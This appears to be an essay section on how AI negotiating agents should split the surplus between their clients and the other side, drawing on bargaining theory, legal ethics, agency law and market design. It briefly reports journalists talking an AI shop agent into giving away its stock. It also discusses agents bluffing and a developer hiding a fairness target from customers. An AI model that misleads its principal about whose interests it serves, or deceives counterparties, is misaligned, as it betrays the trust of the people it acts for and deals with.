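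Prices from similar sales could serve the same purpose for goods that change hands often. If the owner of the folding bicycle had known that a similar one had sold for 65 dollars, her agent would have had a reason to turn down 38, even if it was a weak negotiator. Neither agent would have to reveal a limit. Using past prices wouldn't guarantee either side half the surplus, and it would carry over any unfairness in those prices. But it would help most when one agent is much weaker than the other.

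Secrecy between an agent and its own principal can cause trouble too. Sellers in Project Deal who named higher asking prices generally got more for their items, although some of them may have owned better things. If people learn that their agents propose a fair split based on what they say in the interview, they have a reason to exaggerate there as well, and the agent would then pass on the inflated figure in good faith.

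Vaccaro thinks capable agents could help people who have never had the time to learn to negotiate or the money to hire someone who can. She also warns that the best agents may go mainly to people who already have the most resources. Project Deal couldn't test this because it assigned the models at random.

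## Loyalty to the client and fairness to the other side: the search for negotiation norms

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers get a good deal for a client while respecting a fair outcome. The negotiations include haggling over a purchase, customer-service disputes and pay offers.

According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, two people with knowledge of the company's thinking described these talks to the newspaper. The other details each come from a single unnamed person. Anthropic is said to be studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other (凤凰网). It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. It has explored using a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's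 task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. Anthropic therefore slightly overstated the case when it wrote in April that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The main gap in the law is a standard for how hard such a program may bargain.

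### A seller's agent that stops at 80

The bicycle seller would accept 60 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 100. If the buyer has a weak agent, a tough agent could get the seller 90. An agent trained on the Nash or equal-gains rule would settle for 80, leaving the buyer, a stranger, with 10 dollars the seller could have had. The seller chose the agent to act for her and never agreed to be generous. She can also switch to a rival company whose agent will get her the 90.

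This objection counts against every joint target, including the summed-payoff rule, which would let her agent sell at 61. An agent that gives way easily isn't fair either, because persuasive people can get more from it without needing more. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

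But if every customer switches to a tough agent, they all do worse. Suppose two fair agents split the 40 dollars evenly, and a fair agent that meets a tough one accepts 10. When two tough agents meet, three quarters of their talks fail and the rest end in an even split. The average gains are then:

| Own agent | Other agent is fair | Other agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 20 | 10 |
| Tough | 30 | 5 |

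A tough agent is the better choice as long as fewer than two thirds of the others are tough. If customers keep switching to tough agents until that point, they average about 13 dollars per negotiation, when they could all have had 20. They would gain from a limit that bound every agent, but a customer would lose if only their own agent were bound.

A principal may also give up less than the objection assumes. The ruthless agents in Project Swap did better than the cooperative ones by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Colliander notes that upgrading from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference. In Vaccaro's 180,000 negotiations, warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. The second result supports good manners more than fair division, though, since a warm agent might charm the other side into giving up most of the surplus.

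A developer could also hide the target and hope that nobody notices, since people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice their disadvantage. This might keep customers, but it would deceive them about whose side their agent is on.

### What lawyers owe the other side

Lawyers' rules may offer Anthropic little guidance on fair outcomes, because they mostly regulate how a lawyer reaches a deal. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to lie to other people about the law or a material fact, meaning one that matters to the deal. Lawyers must also disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it.

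Todd, in a column for the D.C. Bar, writes that the rule "permits a degree of guile". Its official comments exempt most estimates of value and most statements about what a client would settle for. Course materials from the University of Texas School of Law add that lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side relevant facts. If the bicycle seller's agent followed the same rule, the results would look roughly like this:

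| What the seller's agent does | Under the lawyers' rule |
|---|---|
| Claims that she won't take less than 85 | Usually allowed |
| Calls the bicycle "worth at least 100" | Usually allowed |
| Doesn't mention a flaw that nobody asked about | Usually allowed, unless it assists a fraud |
| Invents a rival offer of 90 | Probably forbidden |
| Claims that old brakes are new | Forbidden |

A permitted bluff can closely resemble a forbidden lie. *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024) discusses an example from a 2006 opinion by the bar association's ethics committee. An employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost 100 dollars per employee while knowing that it will cost 20, because that is a false statement of material fact. The same lawyer may claim that the company will never agree to the benefit, even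 if it would. According to the summary on Ezel, the committee also explained that the rule on candour in court does not hold negotiators to a higher standard.

A norm against exploiting mistakes would go further than this. The State Bar of Arizona describes a lawyer who learns from a new prognosis that an injured client won't need the expensive care the other side expects to pay for. The lawyer can't lie about the costs, but it isn't clear whether he may stay silent.

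A lawyer's silence in a negotiation can endanger the other party's life. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a 1962 Minnesota case, the defence's doctor found a life-threatening aneurysm in an injured young man whose own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers said nothing and settled for $6,500. The state's supreme court upheld a decision to undo the settlement, because the young man had been a minor and the judge who approved it hadn't known about the aneurysm. The court did not find that the lawyers had a duty to tell him.

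Contract law is somewhat stricter about mistakes. If a hotel lists a $200 room at $20 and a guest's agent can see the error, a court may let the hotel out of the contract. An agent that points out such errors would often spare its principal a deal that wouldn't have been enforceable anyway.

Loyal advocacy within these limits is the easiest position for one developer to adopt alone. Its customers give up only what they would have gained by lying or exploiting the other side's mistakes. Its agents can even stop bluffing and lose little, because they can ask for 85 dollars without claiming that this is the seller's limit. Honesty also helps when buyers are suspicious. Suppose a purchase gains the buyer 20 dollars if the seller's agent is telling the truth and costs him 60 if it isn't. His agent should buy only if it puts the chance of a lie below 25%. A developer whose agents never lie would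 close sales that other companies' agents lose because buyers distrust them.

Regulators could set the limits instead. The Project Swap researchers, as Colliander reports, point out that US stockbrokers must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. These requirements would make the agent a better advocate, but the person with the weaker advocate would still get the worse deal, and a sale at 99 dollars can happen without anyone making a false statement.

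### Letting the client choose

The law of agency covers people who agree to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under that person's control, such as estate agents and company officers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and obey the principal's lawful instructions. An AI agent that pursues a fairness target chosen by the seller easily meets this standard, but one that pursues a target its developer hid inside the model does not. If the buyer is the seller's neighbour and she wants a price they can both be happy with, an agent that gets her 95 has done its job badly.

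Anthropic's signed document could record such a choice. Lawyers work similarly, since the client decides whether to settle. They must also consult the client about the means, as the training materials *Out of Bounds Negotiations Ethics* note. But Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* observes that users sometimes tune out an agent's repeated requests for approval, and describes a mode in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, shows its whole plan first. A negotiating agent could likewise ask its user to approve a lowest price, a target split and a list of facts it may reveal, and check back only if the talks go outside those limits.

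Here the principal makes the choice and bears any loss from it, so the loyalty objection mostly disappears, and a developer can offer the choice without waiting for its rivals. The weakness is that a principal in a strong bargaining position, such as a landlord with twenty applicants, has little reason to ask for an even split, while a tenant who needs a flat by Friday would be glad of one. Most people will also leave the default setting alone, so the developer who sets it still has much of the power over the split.

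It is also unclear who would owe the duty of loyalty. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The duty would therefore have to fall on the developer, which may have customers on both sides of the same sale. A law firm in that position would need the informed consent of both clients, and would sometimes have to decline the work even with that consent.

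### Bargains that courts undo

Courts do occasionally look at the outcome. In *Jones v. Star Credit*, a 1969 New York case, a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900, plus credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. The judge found the contract unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce, and let them keep the freezer for the roughly $620 they had already paid. In Louisiana, someone who sells land for less than half its market value can generally have the sale undone.

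Under these doctrines, courts compare the price with the market value, not one side's gain with the other's. If similar bicycles sell for 95 dollars, no court will object to a price of 99, although the buyer keeps only 1 dollar of the 40-dollar surplus. Courts would also accept the cleaner's wage of 20 dollars an hour if hotels in the town pay that much. So the law rules out terms far from the market rate but settles almost none of the disagreement between the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules.

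The limit is useful to developers because it binds all of them equally, so an agent that refuses to propose terms a court would strike down puts its principal at almost no disadvantage. Such refusals would help people who would never sue, since few buyers will hire a lawyer over a freezer or a folding bicycle.

### An even split built into the model

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, distinguish fairness that comes from a process outside the agents from fairness that comes from the agents' own aversion to inequality. If fairness depends on the agents' aversion to inequality, their developer decides what counts as fair, and customers with strong bargaining positions get less than they could have negotiated. Tomašev and colleagues note that preferences about fairness vary between cultures, which makes it awkward for one company to decide what is fair for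 users everywhere.

The case for a built-in target gets stronger as the developer grows. Suppose a developer's agents represent 60% of all buyers and 60% of all sellers, matched at random. When one of its customers gains an extra dollar in a negotiation, an average of 60 cents comes from another of its customers. If the developer served everybody, making its agents tougher would only move money among its customers and prevent some sales. It would not benefit them as a group, although each customer would still prefer to be the only one with a tough agent.

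The same policy hurts a small developer, because nearly every concession its agents make goes to another company's customer. Its agents may also fail to agree with agents trained on a different rule. The developer could limit the damage by having its agents propose an even split only to agents with credentials showing they will do the same, and bargain normally with the rest. Its customers would then benefit from fair deals with each other and lose little elsewhere. The credentials would have to be hard to fake, because a tough agent would gain by claiming to be fair.

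### House rules for the whole market

A marketplace can avoid this problem by imposing one rule on every agent that trades there, such as a price halfway between the two sides' limits. No agent then loses customers for being fairer than its rivals. But the marketplace's owner chooses the rule and has its own interests.

Uber already sets both what passengers pay and what drivers earn. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites an Oxford analysis of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more, while drivers' hourly earnings before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. A neutral rule would need someone other than the platform to check that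 it isn't taking a growing share of the surplus.

Competition law restricts these rules too. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software that landlords used to set rents, and treated the company as a party to the landlords' coordination. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' current nonpublic data in its models. A rental marketplace that collected every landlord's private limit to set fair rents would hold very similar information, and would need to show that landlords couldn't use it to raise rents together.

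A store may also keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop there for its user, and a federal judge blocked Comet from the store. In August 2026 an appeals court vacated that order, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The case continues. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, raises the same worry about car dealers, who control which prices they disclose and on what conditions, so even the best agent can do little for a buyer if the dealer won't talk to it.

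If only one marketplace adopts an even split, buyers and sellers who expect to get more than half of the surplus will trade elsewhere. The weaker bargainers on both sides will stay, and they would do well with each other. That would be a decent result for bicycle sales if enough people stayed, but it would do little for tenants, because they need the landlords who left. A single developer can introduce such a rule only if it also runs a marketplace.

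### Equal credits and equal agents

Tomašev and colleagues discuss a different remedy, equalising what people bring to the market and letting their agents compete. They build on a 1981 thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwrecked people receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on an island. The result passes the "envy test" if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover shells to their own. In the AI version, each user's agent gets the same amount of a special currency to spend on shared resources, such as computing power.

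For example, suppose the two musicians, Luke and Matthew, each get 100 credits to bid for a month's evenings, 8 at the weekend and 22 on weekdays. Luke values a weekend evening as much as three weekday ones, and Matthew values all evenings equally. If a weekend evening costs 12.50 credits and a weekday one about 4.55, Luke buys all 8 weekend evenings and Matthew buys all 22 weekday ones.

| Measured in weekday evenings | Luke | Matthew |
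|---|---|---|
| Own evenings | 24 | 22 |
| The other man's evenings | 22 | 8 |
| Half of each kind | 23 | 15 |

Neither envies the other, and both do better than if they had split each kind of evening equally. Matthew's tolerance for noise gives him no advantage, because the auction has no disagreement point that he could threaten to fall back on.

Equal credits don't make the agents equally skilled, though, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the weekend evenings are sold first, one at a time, and Matthew's agent works out how much Luke wants them. It bids 14 credits for each. If Luke's agent keeps bidding slightly more, Luke wins only 7 and has about 2 credits left. Matthew gets the eighth for 14 and then all the weekdays. Luke values his own evenings at the equivalent of 21 weekday evenings and would value Matthew's at 25, so the auction now fails the envy test.

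The people who run the auction decide what is for sale and who gets credits, and people without agents are left out unless someone provides for them separately. The scheme disadvantages those who would otherwise have used their money to outbid others, so it matters whether they can buy extra credits with dollars. If they can, Rita will soon have more credits than Pete. One developer could run such a scheme alone for things it controls, such as its customers' access to its servers at busy times, but not for flats or jobs. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single company controls how far an agent economy is sealed off from the ordinary one, because that depends on everyone's choices together.

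Giving everyone an equally strong agent would deal with the musicians' second problem. A government could pay for this with taxes, as it pays for defence lawyers in criminal trials. It could also require developers to offer their best negotiating model to everyone at a low price, in which case the developers, and perhaps their other customers, would bear the cost. If a single developer gave its best model away, its users would at first gain at everyone else's expense. But anyone could join them, and their advantage would shrink as more people did.

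The same model can bargain better for a user who pays for more computing time. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate far more often than people can, and compare this to high-frequency trading. Suppose the lowest prices that sellers of similar bicycles would accept are spread evenly between 60 and 100 dollars. An agent with enough computing time to bargain with 3 sellers will find a lowest price of 70 dollars on average, while one that can bargain with 39 will find 61. Equal access would therefore have to cover computing time as well as the model, and sellers would need some protection from thousands of agents that start negotiations and never buy.
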